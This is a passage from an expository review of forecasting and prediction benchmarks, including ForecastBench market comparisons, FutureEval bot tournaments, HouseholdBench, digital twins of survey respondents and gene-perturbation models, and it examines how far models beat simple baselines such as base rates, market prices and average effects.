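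A new human sample would settle some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute promised new superforecasts for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. No results seem to have appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 19 November 2026) still linked to the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

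### 527 entries against the market price

In August 2026 a writer using the name Dominus compared ForecastBench's entries with the market price instead of with the superforecasters (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*, Effective Altruism Forum). The comparison covered 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus repeatedly resampled each entry's questions to test whether chance could explain its average difference from the price. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the price by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were worse than the price and none was better.

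Two entries came close. Cassi's system from May 2026 improved on the market price by 0.0220 Brier points (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' median improved on it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Dominus reports uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 for them, arguing that other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, whose reputation comes from earlier forecasts, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because of its rank on the same leaderboard.

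Dominus describes the 442 entries as having done worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A system that submitted the price in its prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the newer price on average, and could be among the 442. The entries also span 33 rounds, so many of them are old models.

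Dominus therefore calculated the score a system would get by submitting the market price in its prompt as its forecast. On 11 August that score was 70.93, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no higher. The table lists this score with others for market questions.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own baseline runs, without the price | 51.5 |
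| The institute's own baseline runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The two rows of baseline runs come closest to a controlled experiment, because the institute gives its own models the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 points. The typical run with the price still scored below the price itself, so the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse on average.

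The figures in the table apply only to that August. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. Newly resolved questions had raised the average difficulty, which is used to calculate every score. Part of any gap between an AI system's August score and the superforecasters' April score would therefore be an artefact of the scale.

About half the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Even a forecaster with perfect foresight would gain little on such questions (0.038 on average if the price is 4% and that is the true probability). This is one reason to be careful with the finding that nobody beat the price. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the price on questions where the price was least certain. The difference between the most and least certain groups of questions was 0.035, twice the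 superforecasters' margin over the market.

### Similar forecasts without copying

Many entries closely resemble the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and one anonymous system among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that this does not prove copying. Outside developers do not publish their prompts, and a system may have used the price it was given or looked up a newer one.

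A system might also have reached a similar figure from the same evidence the traders used. This is especially likely on near-certain questions, since any sensible forecaster will give about 1% to an event that the market puts at 1%. Frequent agreement on a set full of such questions is therefore weak evidence that the system copied the market price. Exact matches at unusual values, or forecasts that move whenever someone changes the price in the prompt, would be stronger evidence.

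The superforecasters saw the market prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Reaching that judgement may have taken some work. A forecast that agrees with the market for good reasons looks the same in the data as one where a model copied the price.

### Forecasts without the price

Withholding the price shows more directly what models can work out for themselves. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 265 Polymarket questions with prices between 10% and 90%, which excludes near-certain cases. Each model could search the web up to three times. With the price available, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market. Without it, the leading companies' models scored 0.055 to 0.075 worse, a difference several times as large as any effect of the training that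 Afifi and colleagues were studying.

Without the market price, every model Afifi and colleagues tested did worse on average than always saying 50%, which requires no information and would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). They present these results as a success for their small trained model, which scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

This may understate what models can do with better research. The test used past events, so a filter blocked pages that might contain later information. In one example, it rejected the first two pages the model tried to open. Claude Opus 4.5 was also about a year old by then. Still, the market's advantage was large, and it persisted on the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, where the market scored 0.232 and the best model 0.274.

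Li and colleagues tested models without search on a broader set of Polymarket questions and found a small margin over the base rate. On the newer questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate, which is a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older Chinese model, was indistinguishable from the constant forecast, and a 7-billion-parameter version was worse. The Claude models' margin may be overstated, because three of the four had training data from after the start of the test period. Some of it could also come from recognising which topics have higher or lower base rates.

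Some evidence suggests that models can improve on a price they have seen. In a test described in *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which used markets about which words companies will use, researchers told a model to start from the price and revise it using news and transcripts from the previous quarter. A combination of the revised forecast and the price had a lower Brier score than the price alone. The model's revisions beat the market when the price was in the middle of the range, which fits Dominus's finding about where forecasters do best relative to the market.

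### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, avoids two of ForecastBench's problems. AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison does not rely on old human forecasts. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although a bot might still find prices for similar questions on other sites.

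The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no question,

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −28.8. If both teams state the same base rate, the score is zero, so routine knowledge that both teams have gives neither an advantage.

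From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, 99 of which ten professionals also answered. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots with the best scores on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not earn a place through good luck on the shared questions. The argument about Cassi lacks this safeguard. Against the professionals, the team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −1.25 corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03.

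The summer tournament was closer still, with a score of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The best individual forecasters were still human, but professionals took six of the top ten places in summer, including the first four, down from nine in spring. The score depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

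These scores compare the bots with the professionals, but they don't measure how much either team improved on the base rates. Of the yes-or-no questions in spring, 67% resolved "no". Metaculus told its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The best of them came 18th, so more elaborate bots improved on this simple approach. The spring results by question type also suggest that the bots were not relying on "no" answers. They were 2.51 points behind the professionals on yes-or-no questions but 3.47 ahead on numeric ones, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. However, the numeric samples were small, and last quarter's figure is often a good predictor of the next.

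### The margin above base rates and prices

From the Brier scores behind the ForecastBench results, we can roughly estimate how much a system could have achieved by predicting what usually happens or copying market prices. The baseline is 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The last column of the table gives the share of each forecaster's improvement on 0.25 that the simple forecast would also have achieved. The dataset figures come from Murphy's backtest and the market figures from Dominus's analysis.

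| Forecaster and questions | Simple forecast | Its Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system, dataset questions | Base rate of the question type | 0.174 | 0.139 | 69% |
| Cassi, market questions | Price in the prompt | 0.085 | 0.055 | 85% |
| Superforecasters, market questions | Price in the prompt | 0.085 | 0.060 | 87% |

The percentages do not show how anyone arrived at their forecasts. Cassi's system may have worked out much of the information in the market price from news reports, but a score that the price alone would have earned is not evidence of this.

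The best forecasters still made a nontrivial improvement on base rates and market prices. Murphy's system removed about a fifth of the error left by the base rates. Cassi's score was 35% lower than the score of the price in its prompt, and 29% lower than the score of the newer price, which a system with web access could have looked up. The 95% interval for the second figure is wide, at roughly 7% to 52%, and the result is not statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Most other entries scored about the same as the price or worse.

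The superforecasters beat the market price by about as little as Cassi did. Parity between them on market questions therefore means that both slightly improved on a forecast traders had already made. FutureEval is better evidence that the top AI systems now match skilled people, because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

People will often want forecasts of events that no market covers. For these, the results of Afifi and colleagues and of the institute's baseline runs without the market price are discouraging, but FutureEval suggests that well-built systems with good research tools can do much better. These results may not hold for other kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Forecasters with good average scores can also fail to warn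 of unusual events. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% does not show that the forecast was unreasonable, but Alexander describes it as part of a pattern in which forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

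## Do models that predict people's behaviour know the person or only the average?

People mostly go on as before. Someone who has a job this month will probably have one next month, and someone who found the office too cold yesterday may well find it too cold today. A model can therefore predict individuals fairly well from what most people do, or from what each person has done before. It needs some information about the person to do better than the population average, but doing better than the person's own average requires information about what will be different this time.

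### Household finances and the no-change forecast

Economists would like to use language models to simulate how households react to policies such as stimulus payments. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests how close the models are to doing this, using 32 prediction tasks about spending, income, work, housing and expectations drawn from six US household surveys. In each task, the model reads a description of one household, its recent history and the state of the economy, then predicts the household's next survey answer. Fourteen of the tasks test policy responses by adding an outside change, such as a tax rebate or a job loss.

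Huang and colleagues compared 13 language models with two simpler predictors. One is a no-change forecast, which repeats the household's last value or, on the policy tasks, predicts no response. The other is XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They trained XGBoost separately for each task, on up to 400,000 past cases with the same information as the prompts, while the language models had no such training.

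On numeric tasks, the score is a model's total error divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a score below 1 means the model beat that forecast. On categorical tasks, the score is macro-averaged F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Predictor | Numeric error relative to no change (lower is better) | Macro-averaged F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.811 | 0.432 |
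| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.878 | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.905 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.910 | 0.399 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.915 | about 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (best model with downloadable weights) | 1.007 | 0.385 |
| No change | 1.000 | 0.315 |

Seven of the eight proprietary models had at least 5% less numeric error than the no-change forecast, while the eighth and most of the open-weight models roughly matched it. Memorised survey data probably don't explain the successes, because the models did about as well on answers released after their training data ended.

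Beating the no-change baseline on spending may not take much insight into a household, however. One prompt describes a 72-year-old woman living alone who spent $2,135, $22,364 and $4,527 in successive quarters. She then spent $4,824, so repeating the last figure works well. A quarter earlier, the same rule would have predicted $22,364 and missed by almost $18,000, because she had just spent $21,030 on durable goods, perhaps a car. Anyone who knows that people seldom buy a car two quarters running could avoid that error. The household's median spending over past quarters would be a stricter baseline, but HouseholdBench does not include it.

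XGBoost can learn such regularities from past cases, and its lead suggests they account for much of what anyone can predict here. Fable 5.1 came close to XGBoost without any training examples, which would be useful where no past data exist.

A small model can also catch up by learning what is typical. Qwen3.5-4B had a relative error of 1.14 on eight ordinary numeric tasks. Training it on about 100,000 household answers lowered this to 1.00, and averaging 16 of its predictions lowered it to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1. Averaging removes random variation between attempts but adds no information about the household. On the numeric policy tasks, which Huang and colleagues kept out of the training, the same training and averaging reduced the error from 1.43 to 1.13. They describe the gains as carrying over to policy responses, but the model still did worse there than a rule that predicts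 no response.

### Unemployed workers who never find a job

On categorical tasks, the models leaned towards the most common answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it for every item on five of the nine tasks. One task asks whether an unemployed worker will be employed, unemployed or out of the labour force a month later. About half of the workers were still unemployed, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted this for 94% to 100% of all workers in the task. None of the three correctly predicted that any worker would leave the labour force.

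Even so, the models might have been able to give more informative predictions. Suppose a model gives every worker a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding a job and a 20% chance of leaving the labour force. If it must name one outcome, "unemployed" is the best guess for every worker. That guess is right half the time, but the model's macro-averaged F1 is only 0.22, because its F1 is 0.67 for one class and zero for the other two. Asking for probabilities instead would show whether the model could tell the workers apart.

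The single answers are badly wrong for a simulation, though. Out of 100 unemployed people, about 50 would leave unemployment within a month, but in the simulated population between zero and six would.

Five other tasks ask models to predict probabilities that respondents stated themselves, such as their chance of losing their job. The score is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted and stated probabilities. No model beat the no-change forecast on these tasks. On four of them, 26.9% of the reports exactly repeated the respondent's previous report, which gives the no-change forecast a perfect score each time. If someone says 70% again and a model predicts 60%, the model is off by 0.1.

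GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 beat the no-change forecast on reports that had changed, but they lost more on unchanged reports than they gained on changed ones. Their success on changed reports is also less impressive than it sounds, because the no-change forecast is wrong on all of them by definition.

### Responses to policy

The policy tasks provide the best evidence that the models can do more than repeat a household's last answer. Fable 5.1 reduced the numeric error on these tasks by 13.6%, Claude Opus 5 by 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.7%. Fable 5.1's reduction on the ordinary tasks was smaller, at 10.5%.

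Some of these gains may have little to do with policy. In the task on the 2001 tax rebates, for example, the model predicts a household's total spending over three months. The rebates were worth a few hundred dollars, so the score depends mostly on how well the model predicts ordinary spending. Comparing its answers with and without the rebate in the prompt would isolate the predicted response to the rebate.

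When a task does ask for the response itself, the models can be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues describe a question about how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median answer was 5%, but the three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. For a household that gave the median answer, predicting no response would be off by five percentage points, while the models would be off by 25 to 35. An economist who used the models' answers to plan a stimulus would greatly overestimate spending.

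### 484 outcomes at age 15

Even a very detailed history may be little help in predicting what happens to someone over longer periods. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from a study that has followed children in large US cities since birth. They used more than 15,000 variables recorded up to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and chose and scored the best one on separate data.

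The study used R², the metric of the Fragile Families Challenge, on which 0 means no better than predicting the average. The median R² across outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the winning procedure did no better than predicting the average.

Cantrell and colleagues then used a stronger baseline. For each outcome, a program picked the single variable most closely associated with it and fitted a simple regression. The winning procedure's R² was higher by a median of only 0.01. Even among the tenth of outcomes it predicted best, where its median R² was 0.35, the median advantage was 0.06.

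The one-variable regression did better than the winner on 31% of outcomes (not necessarily the same ones), even though it was one of the candidates. With data on only 2,121 families, the procedure that looked best during selection was often not the best on other families.

A large advantage over a one-variable model can also mislead. In predicting the teenagers' measured height, the winning model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a simple regression that used only sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine to the regression, it also reached 0.62. The winner's advantage came from the fact that tall nine-year-olds usually become tall fifteen-year-olds, rather than from complex modelling.

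The Challenge used the same survey to predict six outcomes, and its best entries only modestly beat a four-variable regression designed by an expert. On the outcomes in both studies, Cantrell and colleagues' winning models did about as well as the Challenge's, so a weak automated procedure is unlikely to explain the low scores.

Most of the best-predicted outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course. Examples include whether the child's parents are married to each other (R² of 0.63), body mass index (0.59) and household income (0.53). A no-change forecast would probably do well on some of these, but it can't be made for many of the teenagers' own outcomes, such as grade point average and dating history, because nine-year-olds aren't asked about them.

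These low scores don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this conclusion requires ruling out other explanations, such as small samples and missing information. Missing information can matter a great deal. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger population registry, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

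### Each person's own usual answer

When researchers have many observations of the same person, they can use that person's most common or average answer as a baseline, which often changes the conclusion about a model. Researchers studying heating and cooling ask office workers several times a day whether they would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither. A model trained on one person's answers needs many of them, so Quintana and colleagues grouped people by personality or by similar past answers. They reported that using the group's data improved predictions of a newcomer's preferences.

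In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on one of the two original datasets, which covers 20 people in Singapore, and on data from 72 volunteers of their own. The table gives median scores per person for the Singapore data.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal model, trained on the person's own data | 0.74 | 0.51 |
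| The person's own commonest answer | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Random guesses in the proportions of the person's own answers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best group model based on past answers | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Best group model based on questionnaires | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Commonest answer in the group data | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| One general model for everyone | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The best group model was about as accurate as always giving the person's own most common answer. On macro-averaged F1, every group model did worse than random guesses made in the same proportions as the actual answers. But the personal models did better than always giving the person's most common answer, by four percentage points in accuracy and 0.18 in F1, so readings such as air temperature and heart rate do seem to help predict when somebody wants a change.

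Two people in the Singapore data show why the baseline has to be personal. One answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. This person's model was right 224 times (97.0%) but missed all six occasions when the person wanted a change. Always answering "no change" would have been right 225 times. Another participant wanted to be cooler 97% of the time. The group's most common answer is nearly always wrong for that person, so a group model can become much more accurate just by shifting towards "cooler", without predicting when the person will feel hot.

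Hirsch and colleagues found that a few such people accounted for most of the average gain. Some individual scores improved by about 3,500%, because the general model had scored close to zero for those people. The score for the typical person in the new dataset barely improved.

The replication has weaknesses too. Hirsch and colleagues used default settings, whereas Quintana's team had tuned their models. In the new dataset, the rarest answer appeared an average of only 6.8 times per person. The F1 software scores a class as zero when it is missing from the test data, which lowers all the scores. The random guesses were scored the same way, though, and still beat the group models.

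In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017), DeMasi, Kording and Recht argued that a model that tracks patients' mood should have to beat a personal baseline, each patient's own average mood. Suppose two people rate their mood every day from 0 to 10. One alternates between 7 and 9, and the other between 3 and 5. The overall average is 6 and the variance is 5, of which 4 lies between the two people and only 1 within them. A model that always predicts 8 for the first person and 4 for the second has an R² of 4/5 = 0.8 against the overall average, but zero against each person's own average. Its predictions never change from day to day, so they can't help a doctor distinguish a patient's good days from bad ones. Hamill and Juras's example of two islands produces false skill in the same way.

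### Predicting an experiment's result

Language models have done much better at predicting how groups respond. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In such experiments, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group different material, such as a persuasive message or no message, and compare the groups' average answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and calculated the effect of the material from the differences between the simulated averages.

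Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects.

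Human forecasters are a demanding comparison because they also know which kinds of message usually work. A model that predicted the same effect for every experiment would fail here as well, because its predictions would have no correlation with the results. GPT-4 must therefore have distinguished stronger effects from weaker ones, although it may have done so by recognising familiar types of experiment.

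GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, however, and correlation does not measure this. A model that always predicts exactly twice the true effect has a correlation of 1, but its error is as large as if it had predicted no effect. GPT-4's predictions are therefore better for choosing which of several messages to test than for estimating how much a message will achieve. In a second collection, of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert predictions.

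Predicting an average is easier than predicting a person because individual differences cancel out. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25. With 1,700 participants, about the average for these experiments, the measured effect has a standard error of only 1.2 points.

A model that predicts both averages exactly also predicts the experiment's result exactly. But half the participants have an expected answer of 50 and half of 55, so the variance due to the message is 2.5² = 6.25, compared with 25² = 625 within the groups. The model accounts for 6.25/631.25, or about 1%, of the variation between individual answers. A campaign could rely on it to choose a message, but it would be almost useless for predicting how a particular voter will answer.

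### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Companies already sell such twins for market research. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset averaged 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. The 88% figure shows how close the twins are to the best possible score, but not how much of that score a generic guess would get.

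Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the same dataset to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and gave the same questions to GPT-4.1 under several conditions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale.

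| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 earlier questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.734. Giving the model the person's full set of earlier answers removes only about 5% of the remaining error. Compared with giving it 14 demographic facts, the reduction is less than 1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

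The twins do better on correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. The additional information clearly helped here. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the fuller twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

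The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people the twins represented (0.252).

The twins were not especially good at predicting group averages either. Their average answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking only ten people. This does not contradict the results of Ashokkumar and colleagues, because an experiment's effect is a difference between two averages, and an error that shifts both equally cancels out.

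Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that on personality questionnaires, many models stayed close to guesses about people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though still a limited one.

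Interviews may capture more of the individual than questionnaires do. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises earlier work in which Park and colleagues based twins on long interviews. Measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, these twins scored 0.83 on a large social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographics. That margin is much larger than the one Peng and colleagues found, but they caution that Park's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions.

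Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that honesty matters than that parking fines are enjoyable. A model that predicts the same typical answers for every person can therefore get a high correlation across questions for almost anybody.

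## What did gene-perturbation benchmarks show about predicting the average effect?

When cell biologists correlate predicted and measured changes across thousands of genes, a model can score well by predicting the way cells usually react, whichever gene researchers disturb. Similarly, a digital twin can get a high correlation across survey questions by predicting how people usually answer them.

In a gene-perturbation experiment, researchers use the gene-targeting tool CRISPR to switch off, weaken or activate a chosen gene. They then measure how much RNA each cell contains from each gene, which shows how active that gene is. Control cells go through the same procedure without a target gene. The effect of the perturbation is the difference between the average perturbed cell and the average control cell, recorded as a list of thousands of changes, one for each gene measured. A model receives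 the name of a gene, usually one it has never seen perturbed, and must predict this list. Laboratories can't test every gene in every kind of cell, so accurate predictions would help drug developers decide which experiments to run.

GEARS, an influential early model, uses a database of gene functions to infer a new gene's effect from the effects of related genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) compared it on unseen genes with an earlier deep-learning model, a model of gene networks and a baseline that predicts no change from the control cells. The comparison did not include a baseline that predicts the average effect of the perturbations in the training data, and that baseline turned out to be much harder to beat.

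### Seven deep-learning models against simple rules

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested the models GEARS and CPA, along with five foundation models already trained on large collections of cell measurements. The first task was to predict what happens when researchers activate two genes at once. The models trained on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of another 62 pairs.

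The main baseline was an additive rule, which sums the separately measured effects of the two genes. If activating gene A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts a rise of 3. Every model had a substantially larger error than this rule. The rule uses measurements of the two genes in question, so it does more than predict what usually happens, but it can't predict any interaction between them. None of the models found interactions better than the no-change baseline did.

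The second task was to predict the effects of perturbing single genes not seen in training, using three further datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested five of the seven models on it, and none consistently beat predicting the average effect or using a simple linear model. In the first task, scGPT and two other foundation models had made predictions that, for most genes, did not vary with the perturbation.

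A linear model that had learned from perturbations of another cell line consistently beat every other method, including predicting the average effect. Effects therefore differ between genes in ways that a model can learn, and the deep models mostly failed to learn them.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets and mostly default settings, but they asked the models' developers to check their code. Other teams reached similar results, including Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025).

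### What perturbed cells have in common

Predicting the average effect works well partly because many perturbations have similar effects. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, looked for shared effects in ten datasets. In one, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. They attribute the difference to chromosome damage, because disturbing many different genes destabilises the chromosomes and this type of cell responds by halting division.

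Perturbations can also have similar effects because of which genes were chosen. In one popular dataset, the perturbed genes all help run the same part of the cell. Viñas Torné and colleagues scored how closely each perturbation's effect matched the average effect in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The mean score was 0.76 for that dataset and 0.41 across all ten datasets.

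A standard metric in the field is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from the control cells. Models scored higher on this metric in datasets where perturbations had more similar effects. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between this similarity and the model's score was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT. For perturbations of single genes not seen in training, predicting the average effect scored higher than GEARS, scGPT and CPA in all ten datasets.

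### Measuring from the average perturbed cell

An invented example with four genes shows how the metric gives credit for the shared response. Suppose perturbations on average raise a stress gene by 4 units, lower a cell-division gene by 4 and leave genes C and D unchanged. A new perturbation has the usual effects on the first two genes but also raises C by 2 and lowers D by 2. Its true changes from the control cells are +4, −4, +2 and −2. The table shows the scores for four predictions.

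| Prediction | Predicted changes | Correlation, measured from control cells | Correlation, measured from the average perturbed cell | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average effect | +4, −4, 0, 0 | 0.89 | none | 2 |
| C and D right in direction, half the size | +4, −4, +1, −1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| C and D in the wrong direction | +4, −4, −1, +1 | 0.76 | −1.00 | 4.5 |
| C and D exactly right, usual response missing | 0, 0, +2, −2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 8 |

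When effects are measured as changes from control cells, the average effect has a correlation of 0.89 with the true effect. Even a model that gets C and D backwards scores 0.76, because it predicts the stress and division genes correctly.

Viñas Torné and colleagues propose measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead, by subtracting the average effect from both the prediction and the truth. The true changes become 0, 0, +2 and −2. Predicting the average effect now means predicting four zeros, which get no credit because they have no variation to correlate with the truth. The correlation for the model that gets C and D backwards falls to −1. Weather centres similarly subtract the climate average before correlating forecasts with observations.

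The new correlation also has weaknesses. It gives a perfect score to the prediction with changes half the right size, and it ranks the last prediction in the table above the average effect, although that prediction's squared error is four times as large. Squared error doesn't depend on the reference point, because subtracting the same amount from prediction and truth leaves the difference between them unchanged. Viñas Torné and colleagues add that the new correlation is unreliable for weak perturbations, since a few cells can change the direction of a small effect.

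With the new reference, every method scored low on unseen single genes in real data. The foundation model scGPT scored slightly higher than the others, whereas predicting the average effect had scored highest with the old reference.

They also used centroid accuracy to measure how well each prediction identifies its own perturbation. This is the share of other perturbations whose true results are further from the prediction than its own perturbation's true result is. Predicting the same result for every perturbation scores 0.5 on average over a full set, because that prediction is closer to one true result in any pair, which makes one comparison right and the other wrong. On average, the models barely beat this constant prediction.

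scGPT did better on some groups of genes, such as those that build the cell's protein-making machinery. It could also partly distinguish perturbations that badly destabilise chromosomes from those that don't. This is more than knowing the average effect, but it may amount to knowing the usual effect for a family of genes. A narrower reference class would then explain some of scGPT's success.

### When a repeat of the experiment loses to the average

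Predicting the average also does well on squared error, which changing the reference point does not explain. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that most genes barely respond to any particular perturbation, so a metric that counts all genes equally gives little weight to the few that do.

One test of the metrics split the cells from each perturbation into two random halves and used one half to predict the other. This imitates a repeat of the experiment, so it should be close to the best possible prediction. On one large dataset, with only 32 cells in each half, this prediction had a larger unweighted squared error than predicting the average effect did.

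A simple calculation shows how the average effect can predict half of the data better than the other half does. Suppose there are 1,000 genes and a perturbation moves 25 of them 3 units away from the average effect. Measurement error has a variance of 1 for each gene in each half. Predicting one half from the other adds the errors of both, giving a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. The average effect comes from so many cells that its own error is negligible, so its mean squared error is 1 from the noise in the half being predicted plus 25 × 3²/1,000 = 0.225 from the 25 genes it gets wrong, a total of 1.225. On those 25 genes alone, the average effect has an error of 1 + 9 = 10, while predicting from the other half still has an error of 2.

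Mejia and colleagues therefore weight each gene by how clearly its activity differs between the perturbation being tested and all the others. With these weights, the repeat ranked first and the average effect did much worse. They also calculate a weighted R² relative to the average perturbed cell, so the average effect can never score above zero.

A metric like this can also be used to train models. On pairs of genes, a version of GEARS trained on ordinary squared error had a median weighted R² of −0.07, about as good as predicting the average effect. Training it on the weighted error raised this to 0.56. Training on ordinary squared error does little to make a model learn about the few genes that respond, and the unweighted metrics had hidden this fault in GEARS as well as making the average look good.

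This doesn't overturn Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' result on gene pairs, because the two papers used different baselines. Mejia and colleagues showed that the retrained GEARS beats the average effect, whereas Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found the additive rule hard to beat. Retraining also improved predictions for unseen single genes much less. For those genes, the retrained model beat the average when Mejia and colleagues restricted the test to the 5% of perturbations with the most responding genes.

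### The claim that the metrics were at fault

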